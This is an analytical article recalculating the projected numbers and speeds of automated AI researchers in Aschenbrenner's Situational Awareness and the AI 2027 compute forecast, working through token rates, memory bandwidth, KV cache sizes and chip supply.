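# How many automated AI researchers could run at once: the projections in Situational Awareness and AI 2027

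## How a stock of chips is turned into a number of researchers

An automated AI researcher is an AI system that can do the work of a human AI researcher, from reading the literature and coming up with ideas to coding experiments and interpreting the results. A company with such a system could run many copies at once, and its stock of chips would determine how many. Two widely read forecasts estimate that number. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected about 100 million "human-equivalent" researchers in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In April 2025 Romeo Dean published *Compute Forecast*, the computing forecast behind *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario from the AI Futures Project. He projected that the leading company would run 300,000 copies of its model in early 2027 and 600,000 by the end of that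 year, at tens of times human speed.

How suddenly the workforce would grow depends on how much computing the first such system needs to run. If it needs little, the chips that trained it can immediately run a research staff larger than any laboratory's, but if it needs a lot, the staff starts small. The philosopher Toby Ord considers the second case in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). If each task needs a hundred times as much computing, the same chips can take on only 1 percent as many tasks. For a while, the first human-level systems might even cost more than people who do the same work.

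### What a copy is

A trained language model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training is the process of finding good values for them, and it occupies a vast number of chips for months. Inference is running the finished model to produce output, which can be done on any suitable hardware. A copy is one running instance of the model, with its own task and working memory.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report, points out that an operator can copy a system's memory as well as its weights, and can start, stop and resume instances as needed. This removes most of the cost of hiring for a laboratory. Aschenbrenner imagines a company that onboards one automated researcher and then copies it.

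Training a model takes so much computation that the same chips can afterwards run many copies of it. Dean uses the rule of thumb that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training text. (A token is the unit of text a language model reads or writes, about three quarters of an English word.) Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, the figure that the research group Epoch AI applied to OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. So the computation used to train a model on 15 trillion tokens would, in theory, be enough to write 45 trillion more. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects the resources used to train a very powerful model to be enough to run "millions of instances" of it, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

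What counts as one copy is partly a matter of convention. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, describes one model on one cluster that keeps up conversations for a hundred virtual friends, and counts the friends rather than the hardware. The research forecasts count tasks in much the same way.

One copy does not necessarily do the work of one person, either. In *AI 2027*, 200,000 copies of the fictional model Agent-3 are equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times normal speed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls the number of copies an inadequate measure of capability, partly because copies running in parallel may not produce independent work.

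### From tokens to human-equivalents

To get from chips to people, forecasters use tokens as the common currency:

human-equivalents = tokens produced per hour ÷ tokens that stand for one human hour

A human-equivalent is the output of one person working at normal speed. Speed is how fast one copy works compared with one person, written as 1x, 20x or 100x. Multiplying the number of copies by their speed gives the number of human-equivalents.

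Suppose a group of chips generates 1 million tokens a second, or 3.6 billion an hour, and that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, as Aschenbrenner assumes. The chips then do the work of 600,000 people. They could run 600,000 copies at human speed or, ignoring losses, 6,000 copies at 100 times human speed, each generating about 167 tokens a second.

Nobody sells copies at 1x. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) takes 35 tokens a second as roughly the slowest speed users find acceptable, which is 21x on this scale.

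The same formula converts the 45 trillion tokens in the earlier example into 7.5 billion human hours, enough for about 850,000 human-equivalents working day and night for a year. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky had earlier estimated several hundred million copies running for a year each. His estimate comes from a framework in which training takes far more compute relative to running the model.

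The weak point of the calculation is the denominator, the number of tokens a human thinks per minute. Aschenbrenner uses 100 as a rough order of magnitude, based on the pace of an internal monologue. Epoch AI uses a faster estimate of human thought, 380 words a minute, which comes to about 30,000 tokens an hour, or 500 a minute. The choice affects both the number of researchers and the speed of each copy. A model that writes 100 tokens a second runs at 60 times human speed by Aschenbrenner's estimate and 12 times by Epoch AI's.

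A different method is to count the tokens a model uses on a job that takes a person an hour. Epoch AI puts that at 100,000 to 1 million for GPT-5 on a set of software tasks. The chips in the toy example would then do the work of between 3,600 and 36,000 people, instead of 600,000. This seems the better measure where it is available, since it is based on finished work rather than thinking, but it covers only tasks the model can already do.

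### Why fast copies cost more

The toy example traded copies for speed without loss. Real chips allow this only within limits, because of how a model produces text. The model first processes the whole request, many tokens in parallel. Then it writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips must move the model's weights from memory to the processors, along with the copy's KV cache, which stores intermediate results for all the text the copy has read and written so far. The speed of writing therefore usually depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can move from its memory each second.

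Operators group requests into batches because moving all those weights to write one token for one copy would be wasteful. The chips load the weights once and use them to write the next token for every copy in the batch. Epoch AI worked through the numbers for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The weights take up 500 gigabytes and the rack can move 576 terabytes a second, so one pass over the weights takes 0.87 milliseconds, regardless of the number of copies. With about 8,500 tokens of text in memory, each copy's KV cache adds only half a microsecond. Past roughly 870 copies, the arithmetic takes longer than moving the data, so the rack's total output stops rising and extra copies only slow down the others.

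The table applies Epoch AI's formula to batches of different sizes, without allowing for inefficiency. The last column converts at 6,000 tokens per human hour, so it measures the amount of text produced rather than research ability.

| Copies in the batch | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, whole rack | Human-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | 1,150 | 690 |
| 100 | 1,090 | 109,000 | 65,000 |
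| 870 | 770 | 667,000 | 400,000 |
| 8,700 | 77 | 667,000 | 400,000 |

Cutting the batch from 8,700 copies to 870 makes each copy ten times faster, so total output stays the same. Below 870, speed no longer rises enough to make up for the lost copies. Cutting the batch from 870 copies to one makes the remaining copy only 1.5 times faster and reduces total output by 99.8 percent.

Measured performance is worse, especially at the fast end. When Epoch AI fitted the formula to 111 real test runs, the chips reached about 30 percent of their nominal bandwidth, and every step carried a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds. That delay alone holds a copy to 200 steps a second, however small the batch. (A common trick, in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check, gets more than one token out of a step.)

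Operators can also speed up a copy by spreading the model over more chips, so that each chip has fewer weights to move. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, whose estimate Aschenbrenner relies on, estimated that operators can replace k³ copies with one that runs k² times faster. If k is 10, one copy at 100x speed replaces a thousand copies at 1x, and nine tenths of the output is lost. Applied to the toy example, starting from 1x, this rule leaves 600 copies at 100x, rather than the 6,000 calculated by assuming no loss.

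Companies can speed up a model by spreading it over more chips, but only up to a point, because the chips must combine their results several times in every layer. In the basic formula in *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025), the delay from this communication grows with the square root of the number of chips, while the rest of the time per token shrinks. For Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, the formula gives a minimum of about 4 milliseconds per token on some 25 H100 chips, or around 240 tokens a second. Adding chips beyond that makes the model slower. The fastest comparable service that Erdil cites ran at about 150 tokens a second. Smaller models and chips with faster memory allow higher speeds.

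Memory capacity also limits how many copies can run at once. The rack in Epoch AI's example holds 13.4 terabytes. Once the model's weights are loaded, the remaining space fits about 46,000 KV caches of 8,000 tokens each, but only about 2,900 of 128,000 tokens. Long caches also take longer to read. Epoch AI estimates that all the chips of this generation sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second with the short requests and 500 million with the long ones, a fortyfold drop. Automated researchers would probably make requests closer to the long ones, since coding sessions already run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

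### Dividing by a brain instead

An older method divides the available computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, rather than using tokens. Epoch AI made this calculation for OpenAI in 2025, assuming the company's inference chips performed about 10²⁵ operations a day. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform 8.6 × 10¹⁹ a day, so the chips would be equivalent to roughly 100,000 workers.

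The method doesn't depend on a particular AI model, and Shiller notes that counting operations avoids having to decide where one AI individual stops and another starts. Its weakness is that the brain figure is uncertain. The usual 10¹⁵ operations a second comes from a 2020 estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, while *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) reports a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ and no canonical answer. At the top of that range, the 100,000 workers become about 1,200. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from Carlsmith's number and raises it to 10²⁴ operations a year for the hardest tasks, with a factor of 100 of uncertainty in either direction. At 10²⁴ operations a year per worker, OpenAI's chips would supply fewer than 4,000 workers.

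Even if we knew exactly how much computing the brain does, we would not know how much an AI needs for the same work. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion operations per token. At 100 tokens a minute, that is at most a trillion operations a second, a thousandth of the brain estimate or less, which is why counts based on tokens can be so much higher. Anyone who counts in tokens has to assume, perhaps wrongly, that a model using so little computing could do a researcher's job.

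### The choices behind any count

Every forecaster has to decide whose chips to count, since one company holds only a fraction of the world's. The forecaster must also decide what share of those chips runs researchers, because training, experiments and paying customers need the rest. Aschenbrenner sets aside half for experiments, while Dean gives the researchers 6 percent. The choice of model determines how much chip time a token takes, and the amount of text each copy keeps in memory can change that many times over. Defensible values for the number of tokens in a human hour range from 6,000 to 1 million. Finally, the forecaster must pick a speed, because beyond a certain point, running fewer, faster copies on the same chips produces less text in total.

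## Aschenbrenner's 100 million

Aschenbrenner calculates his figure of 100 million from prices. In a footnote to *Situational Awareness*, he estimates what it would cost to rent a 2027 fleet of chips for an hour, then how many tokens that money would buy.

He expects a fleet of "10s of millions" of A100-equivalents. (The A100 is the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100 and has about a third of its computing power.) An A100 rents for about $1 an hour. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading OpenAI model at the time, cost $0.03 per thousand tokens, so a dollar bought about 33,000. His total of 1 trillion tokens an hour implies 30 million chips:

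30 million chips × $1 per chip-hour × 33,000 tokens per dollar ≈ 1 trillion tokens per hour

Dividing by 6,000, the number of tokens he allows for an hour of human thought, gives 167 million human-equivalents. He rounds this up to 200 million, then sets aside half the chips for experiments, which leaves 100 million. Without the rounding, it would be 83 million. These researchers work day and night, so it would take about 420 million people on a 40-hour week to put in the same hours as the 100 million.

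Using token prices is a reasonable shortcut because they have to cover the time chips sit idle and the work of processing each request's input, which a calculation from chip specifications can easily miss. If the price also includes a profit, each chip could generate more than the 9 tokens a second that Aschenbrenner's numbers imply.

Aschenbrenner puts little weight on the result, writing that "the exact numbers don't matter that much, beyond a simple plausibility demonstration." His argument depends on a workforce vastly larger than the few hundred researchers at a leading laboratory, and even 1 million would be several thousand times as many. He expects the larger workforce to speed up progress only about tenfold, partly because computing power for experiments would stay scarce.

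### A 2024 price for a 2027 model

The calculation applies the price of GPT-4 Turbo to a much more capable model, which would presumably be larger and cost more to run. Aschenbrenner justifies the constant price using the Chinchilla scaling laws, a 2022 DeepMind result about how best to spend a training budget. According to these laws, developers should increase model size and the amount of training text in equal proportion. Training computation grows with the product of the two, so model size grows with the square root of the computation.

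Suppose "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms, rises 10,000-fold. The model then becomes 100 times larger, and each token takes 100 times as much computation. But Aschenbrenner expects better algorithms to supply about half of the growth, measured in powers of ten, which here means 100-fold gains from both algorithms and hardware. If the better algorithms also make the model 100 times cheaper to run, the price of a token stays the same.

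Aschenbrenner acknowledges that gains in training efficiency don't always make a model more efficient to run, but adds that other improvements help only with running it. He also notes that GPT-4 cost less to use in 2024 than GPT-3 had at its release.

Prices since then support him. GPT-5 cost $10 per million output tokens in 2025. Epoch AI's price comparison from May 2026 puts GPT-5.5 at about $30, the price Aschenbrenner's footnote gives for GPT-4 Turbo.

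### Three claims about the workforce

*Situational Awareness* uses the figure of 100 million for two different workforces. When automation begins, the company has 100 million human-equivalents, though it could choose to run about 1 million copies at 100x human speed instead. "Not long after", Aschenbrenner expects 100 million researchers who each work at 100x human speed. That is 10 billion human-equivalents, a hundred times the initial workforce.

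The claim about 1 million fast copies relies on Steinhardt's rule that operators can exchange k³ copies for one that runs k² times faster. Steinhardt derives it in *How fast can we perform a forward pass?* (a forward pass is the computation that produces one token). Most of that computation is multiplying large matrices, which operators can cut into square blocks and spread across chips, one block per chip. If they make the blocks k times narrower, the model occupies k² times as many chips. If they also cut the batch by a factor of k, each chip has k³ times less work per step. But with less work per step, each chip spends more time waiting for data and uses only 1/k of its capacity, so the step finishes k² times faster rather than k³. Because k times fewer copies now run on k² times as many chips, the number of copies per chip falls by a factor of k³.

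Aschenbrenner assumes that copies initially run at 5x and sets k at about 5. He doesn't show the remaining steps, which give a smaller number than his. At 5x, 100 million human-equivalents are 20 million copies. Dividing the copies by 125 and multiplying the speed by 25 leaves 160,000 copies at 125x, or 20 million human-equivalents, which is four fifths less output than before the speedup.

| | Copies | Speed | Human-equivalents |
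|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 million | 5x | 100 million |
| Fast copies, Aschenbrenner's figure | 1 million | 100x | 100 million |
| Fast copies, recalculated with Steinhardt's rule | 160,000 | 125x | 20 million |
| After efficiency gains | 100 million | 100x | 10 billion |

His 1 million roughly follows if he starts with 100 million copies that each already run at 5x. But those copies would amount to 500 million human-equivalents, five times what his chips can support. He seems to have counted human-equivalents as copies. The recalculated workforce is closer to the hundreds of thousands of fast copies in Dean's forecast.

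The speed is plausible. On Aschenbrenner's scale, 125x is about 208 tokens a second. Steinhardt's theoretical estimate for a cluster of A100s is much higher, about 0.7 milliseconds per token, or 1,400 tokens a second. Real systems are slower. From published benchmark data, Epoch AI estimated a fixed delay that limits a copy to 200 steps a second, so reaching 208 tokens a second would require a small model that drafts tokens ahead.

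Running 100 million copies at 100 times human speed would take 60 trillion tokens an hour, 60 times what the fleet could generate at the start. Aschenbrenner thinks the automated researchers would find the necessary efficiency gains as their first project. His precedent is Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model that performed about as well on reasoning tests as the original GPT-4 had a year earlier. It ran about ten times faster and cost nearly a hundred times less. The lower cost matters more than the speed, because a faster copy doesn't add to total output if it uses proportionally more hardware.

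This claim is in tension with the constant price. Aschenbrenner assumes that efficiency gains offset the cost of larger models before automation, then go towards running more copies of a model with fixed abilities afterwards. A company could do one and then the other, but he also expects the automated researchers to build much smarter successors right away, and any gains used to run larger models can't also be used to run more copies.

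### Enough chips, enough tokens

Aschenbrenner's total of a trillion tokens an hour is about 280 million a second. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the GB200, could already produce 500 million to 20 billion tokens a second running Kimi K2.6, depending on the length of the requests. That is between 2 and 70 times Aschenbrenner's total. For requests of 25,000 tokens, which are typical of coding agents, the estimate was 6 billion a second. Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million Blackwell chips by the end of 2025, which made up roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power.

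That counts every owner's chips, though. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. A company with a tenth of the Blackwell chips could have generated 50 million to 2 billion tokens a second, which is between about a fifth of Aschenbrenner's total and seven times that total.

Kimi K2.6 isn't a frontier model, either. GPT-5.5, which is, sells for 7.5 times as much. Epoch AI guesses that half of what OpenAI charges is profit, while Kimi's developer sells nearly at cost, which would make GPT-5.5 about four times as expensive to run. Growth in the number and quality of chips should more than offset this by the end of 2027, since Epoch AI expects capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year. The capacity to run agents has recently grown even faster. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one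 year*, found that it grew almost twice as much as computing power did.

Aschenbrenner's chip count also looks reasonable, even for a single company. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or about 3.5 million A100-equivalents. If that stock also grew 3.4-fold a year, it would pass 30 million A100-equivalents around mid-2027.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates the number of agents instead of tokens, based on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Memory shipped from 2025 through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones. The frontier range happens to include 100 million, but it covers the global supply, and an agent is not a human-equivalent. Each agent writes much faster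 than Aschenbrenner's imagined person thinks, and may need far more text to do the same job.

### What an hour of work costs in tokens

The weakest part of Aschenbrenner's calculation is his estimate of how much text a job takes. He knew that future models would "think" at greater length before answering, but thought his allowance of 100 tokens a minute covered this.

Epoch AI tested a similar conversion in October 2025, when it estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy on tasks that AI could already do. It first estimated OpenAI's daily output from both computing power and usage. OpenAI used about 44 percent of its chips to run models, which was enough to produce between 10 and 100 trillion GPT-5 tokens a day. On the usage side, ChatGPT handled about 4 billion messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, and businesses and developers using the models through their own software added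 a quarter as much again, which made 20 trillion tokens. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

This is nearly 800 billion tokens an hour, so OpenAI was already producing about four fifths of the text Aschenbrenner forecast for 2027. At his rate of 6,000 tokens per human hour, that is the equivalent of 130 million people working around the clock. GPT-5 couldn't do a researcher's job, and he meant his count to apply only to a model that could. But Epoch AI estimated a far smaller workforce even for the tasks GPT-5 could do.

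At 380 words of thought a minute, a person thinks about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would give OpenAI 80 million workers. But a token of human thought may not be equivalent to a GPT-5 token. Epoch AI's other rate, 100,000 to 1 million tokens per human hour, comes from software tasks set by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. This rate lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers.

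The combined estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch AI says this is about 500 times the 100,000 workers it gets by dividing by a brain's computing power, but it is 70 times. These workers have eight-hour days, so 7 million of them are only 2.3 million human-equivalents by Aschenbrenner's round-the-clock standard.

The same rates can be applied to his own fleet. With half the chips reserved for experiments, it writes 500 billion tokens an hour.

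| Basis for an hour of human work | Tokens per hour | Human-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's internal monologue | 6,000 | 83 million |
| Thought at 380 words a minute | 30,000 | 17 million |
| GPT-5 on METR tasks, low end | 100,000 | 5 million |
| GPT-5 on METR tasks, high end | 1 million | 500,000 |

The last two rows are somewhat unfair to Aschenbrenner because they combine GPT-5's token use with GPT-4 Turbo's higher price. His automated researchers cost 18 cents an hour. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 costs $1 to $10 to do an hour's worth of human work, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. Half of Aschenbrenner's fleet rents for $15 million an hour, which would pay for 1.5 to 15 million human-equivalents at GPT-5's rates.

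None of these rates comes from AI research itself. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would convert to, so 6,000 tokens an hour could be too high for some jobs. Research seems unlikely to be one of them, because it involves long stretches of coding and debugging, much like the METR tasks, and many failed attempts. Usage inside technology companies also suggests a high number. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. That is 125,000 an hour over an eight-hour day, during which the employees were also doing their own jobs.

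Even the lowest figure in the table is more than a thousand times the staff of a few hundred that Aschenbrenner starts from. So although the correction invalidates his figure of 100 million, his broader point about a huge increase in research labor still holds.

### Whether falling prices close the gap

Aschenbrenner's best defense is that the cost of any given level of performance falls quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. In early 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents per question.

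Other estimates of the fall in prices vary, but all are steep. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year. For machine-learning coding tasks, which are closer to a researcher's work, *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* reports a fall equivalent to 64-fold a year.

GPT-5 needed 17 to 170 times as many tokens per human hour as Aschenbrenner assumed. If costs fell 13-fold a year, they would fall by that factor in about one to two years.

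But not all of the decline would help a company run more researchers on its own chips. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that developers may charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. A company that runs its own model doesn't pay that premium, so it gains nothing when the premium disappears. Cheaper chips also lower prices, but Aschenbrenner has already counted them in the size of his fleet.

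A more basic problem is that all these studies hold performance fixed, while the first automated researcher would be at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the recent progress on advanced tests required more expensive models. Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts, improves models mainly by getting them to think for longer (summarized in gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year*, 2026). A developer can spread the one-time cost of training over all its users, but it pays for longer thinking every time someone uses the model. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied with data on how fast the price of a given score falls on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test.

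Ord and Denain could both be right. The best available agent might stay as expensive per hour of work, or get more expensive, while last year's agent gets much cheaper. The $1 to $10 figure for GPT-5 is a single data point from 2025, based on tasks of moderate length, and we can't infer from falling prices for exam questions how the cost of an hour's research changes from one frontier model to the next.

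The timing of efficiency gains matters for Aschenbrenner's forecast because he expects 100 million human-equivalents at the start. If the first capable model needed 1 million tokens to do an hour of human work, his fleet would start with 500,000 human-equivalents. If efficiency then improved 13-fold a year, the same chips would support 6.5 million after one year and about 85 million after two. The automated researchers might speed this up by finding efficiency gains faster than people do, but they would have to start with a workforce of 500,000.

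## AI 2027's hundreds of thousands of fast copies

Dean starts from the world's supply of chips rather than from the price of text, as Aschenbrenner does. By December 2027, Dean expects the world to have 100 million H100-equivalents, each with the processing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The leading AI company would use 15 to 20 percent of them, and 6 percent of that share, or about 1 percent of the world's chips, would run AI researchers.

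### From the world's chips to one company's researchers

Dean puts the stock at 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 and expects it to grow 2.25-fold a year, as chips get 1.35 times as powerful for their size and manufacturers produce 1.65 times as much chip area. High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory to processors, limit production. Dean expects capacity for both to double every year, then divides that growth rate by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make. The supply of silicon wafers hardly limits production before 2028, because AI chips took up at most 3 percent of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the main manufacturer, in 2023.

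The leading company's share of the world's computing power grows too. Dean uses OpenAI as his example, with 5 percent at the end of 2024 and 20 percent three years later. Together with the growth in the world's total, this gives the company about 40 times as much computing power.

Dean labels both of these steps "uncertain but informed". He calls the next step, dividing the company's chips among different uses, a best guess. For the last quarter of 2027, he assigns 35 percent of the chips to running experiments, 22 percent to generating training data, 20 percent to training models, 13 percent to serving customers and 4 percent to monitoring. The remaining 6 percent run the automated researchers, up from 1 percent in 2024. He doesn't assign them more because he thinks a larger workforce would run short of computing power for experiments. He offers little evidence for choosing 6 percent over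 3 percent, which would halve the workforce, or 12 percent, which would double it.

He again labels the last step, from chips to copies, as informed, though it depends on the 6 percent. It also assumes that the scenario's events happen on schedule. In November 2025 *AI 2027* added a note that 2027 had been its single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that its median estimates were somewhat later. If automation came later, the company would have more chips for its first automated researchers.

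| 2027 | Company's chips (H100-equivalents) | Chips for researchers | Copies | Tokens per second, each copy | Model size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 7 million | 400,000 | 300,000 | 230 | 10 trillion |
| Second quarter | 9 million | 600,000 | 400,000 | 290 | 10 trillion |
| Third quarter | 12 million | 800,000 | 500,000 | 360 | 5 trillion |
| Fourth quarter | 15 million | 1 million | 600,000 | 430 | 2 trillion |

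Dean gets the 10 trillion parameters by scaling up GPT-4o, which he takes to have 200 billion. He expects the model to use about 1,000 times as much training computation as GPT-4, and model size to grow with the square root of training computation. This gives 6.3 trillion, which he rounds up to 10 trillion. The model then shrinks during 2027 as the automated researchers find ways to get the same ability from fewer parameters.

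In his summary, he projects a larger workforce than in his table, with about 1 million copies running at 50x human speed by the end of 2027. He equates 50x with 500 words a second, or roughly 670 tokens a second. Together, those copies would write 2.6 times as much text as the 600,000 copies in the table.

The scenario itself has fewer copies. The company runs the 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in March 2027, and in September it runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed. If a person thinks at 10 tokens a second, the Agent-4 copies generate 150 million tokens a second, close to the 180 million in the table for that quarter. The company seems to run fewer but faster copies on roughly the same chips.

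### Fitting the copies into memory

The copies would run on an inference chip that Dean expects the leading company to design for itself in 2027, with AI doing much of the work. The chip would have 60 times the silicon area of an H100, 100 times the processing power and 200 times the memory bandwidth, and would cost $600,000. Its ratio of bandwidth to processing power would therefore be twice the H100's. Dean projects that the ratio for Nvidia's 2027 chips will be about 0.9 times the H100's. With those chips, the same 6 percent would supply less than half the bandwidth.

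Dean works through an example with 1,000 of his chips, each with 17.8 terabytes of memory. At 4 bits per parameter, the 10-trillion-parameter model takes up 5 terabytes. He sets aside 1.8 terabytes for other purposes, which leaves 11 for the KV caches. Each copy keeps 20,000 tokens of text in memory. For every token, each of the model's 250 layers stores two lists of 50,000 numbers, at half a byte per number:

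20,000 tokens × 50,000 numbers × 250 layers × 2 lists × 0.5 bytes = 250 gigabytes

Only 44 caches of this size would fit on a chip. Dean gets 440 by multiplying the cache size by 0.1, in a footnote, to allow for grouped-query attention. Attention is the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier text. It has many parallel parts, called heads, and in grouped-query attention several heads share one set of stored numbers. At 440 copies per chip, the 1,000 chips run 440,000 copies. Each step reads 16 terabytes at 720 terabytes a second, so each copy generates 45 tokens a second.

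At the other extreme, he spreads each model over ten chips and runs only ten copies on it. The 1,000 chips then run 1,000 copies, each at 1,350 tokens a second. This makes each copy 30 times faster but cuts total output by 93 percent.

Current models already achieve the tenfold compression. Eight heads share each set of stored numbers in Llama 3 70B, and sixteen do in the larger Llama 3.1 405B. Kimi K2.6 uses a different method that compresses the cache further. Epoch AI's figures imply that it stores about 35 kilobytes per token, roughly 1/25 of what Dean's formula would give for an uncompressed model of the same dimensions.

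Dean doesn't explain how he arranged the chips to get 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second, but groups of four chips, each serving 300 copies, would produce those figures. At each step, a group would read 5 terabytes of weights and 7.5 terabytes of caches. The four chips can together read 2,880 terabytes a second, which allows 230 steps a second. The same arrangement comes within about 15 percent of his speeds for the other quarters if the weights shrink and each copy's cache stays at 25 gigabytes. By the fourth quarter, caches make up 6 of the 7 terabytes read at each step.

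The summary's 1 million copies at 50x are impossible with caches that large. Each chip would have to serve 100 copies and read 2.5 terabytes of caches per step, which limits them to 288 tokens a second even before counting the weights. A smaller model could have smaller caches, which would make the summary's figure feasible.

The amount of text each copy keeps in memory therefore matters more than the size of the model. Dean's 20,000 tokens is a little low for today's coding agents. In Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), a hardware test that replays real coding sessions, requests average about 27,000 tokens and reach 131,000. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra report in *AgentX* (2026) that long agent sessions now dominate inference traffic, and their own test goes up to 1 million tokens.

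The next table applies Dean's chip and cache sizes to longer texts. It assumes 4,000 chips, his budget for the first quarter, with four chips per model and 230 tokens a second for each copy.

| Text in memory, each copy | Cache | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 tokens (Dean) | 25 GB | 300,000 |
| 27,000 tokens | 34 GB | 222,000 |
| 131,000 tokens | 164 GB | 46,000 |
| 1 million tokens | 1,250 GB | 6,000 |

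The company could instead keep all 300,000 copies at 131,000 tokens each, but they would slow to about 53 tokens a second. Compression as strong as Kimi's would allow about 2.5 times as many copies in each row.

The figures for the chip's memory also conflict. Dean's footnote describes 360 memory stacks of 24 gigabytes, which total 8.6 terabytes rather than 17.8. The smaller figure would cut the 440 copies per chip to about 74. It wouldn't affect the 300,000 faster copies, which need only about 3 terabytes on each chip.

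More seriously, Dean assumes the chips reach their full nominal bandwidth, with no delay between steps. With the 30 percent of bandwidth and 5-millisecond delay that Epoch AI found in real test runs, each of the 300,000 copies would write about 50 tokens a second, less than a quarter of Dean's figure. Using a small model to draft tokens ahead would recover some of the loss, and a chip built for the purpose might have a shorter delay. The 5-millisecond delay alone would rule out every speed in Dean's table unless each step produced more than one token, although he is fairly confident that communication between chips wouldn't change his results much.

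### Both forecasts on one scale

If Dean's speeds are right, his copies would write 0.25 trillion tokens an hour in early 2027 and 0.93 trillion an hour at the end of the year. Aschenbrenner's researchers would write 0.5 trillion an hour on their half of the fleet.

| | Tokens per hour | As copies at 230 tokens a second | Human-equivalents at 1.7 tokens a second | Human-equivalents at 10 tokens a second |
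|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, first quarter | 0.25 trillion | 300,000 | 41 million | 7 million |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5 trillion | 600,000 | 83 million | 14 million |
| *AI 2027*, fourth quarter | 0.93 trillion | 1.1 million | 155 million | 26 million |

Aschenbrenner's 100 million is 333 times Dean's 300,000. Two differences in units account for a factor of 138. Dean counts copies that each think 23 times as fast as a person, while Aschenbrenner counts human-equivalents. Dean also assumes that people think at about 10 tokens a second, six times the rate Aschenbrenner assumes. The remaining factor of 2.4 arises because Aschenbrenner's fleet produces more text and because he rounds 83 million up to 100 million.

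The human speed of 10 tokens a second is approximate. Dean treats 230 tokens a second as 20x, which implies a human speed of 11.5 tokens a second, and 500 words a second as 50x, which implies about 13. Neither forecaster measures finished work. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* puts an hour of human work at 100,000 to 1 million tokens. At that rate, Dean's first 300,000 copies would do the work of 250,000 to 2.5 million people.

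How much work the copies can do also depends on their speed. *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate that about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 could run in parallel, each producing 10 words a second. That matches Dean's number of copies, but at about a seventeenth of the speed.

The two forecasters also count chips differently. Aschenbrenner's 30 million A100-equivalents are about 10 million H100-equivalents, two thirds of what Dean expects the leading company to use in late 2027. Aschenbrenner allocates half of his chips to the automated researchers and values each chip by its rental price. Dean allocates between 400,000 and 1 million to the researchers, and measures the total stock of chips by processing power but calculates the number of copies from memory bandwidth.

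Dean projects a similar amount of text from far fewer chips. In early 2027 he gets about 170 tokens a second from each H100-equivalent, while Aschenbrenner gets about 28. The difference is partly due to the extra bandwidth of Dean's custom chip, and partly because Dean calculates the hardware's best possible performance, while Aschenbrenner uses market prices that already reflect real-world inefficiency.

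### How the forecast compares with 2026

Dean expected the world to have 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and 40 million a year later. In January, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a count of just over 15 million, covering chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

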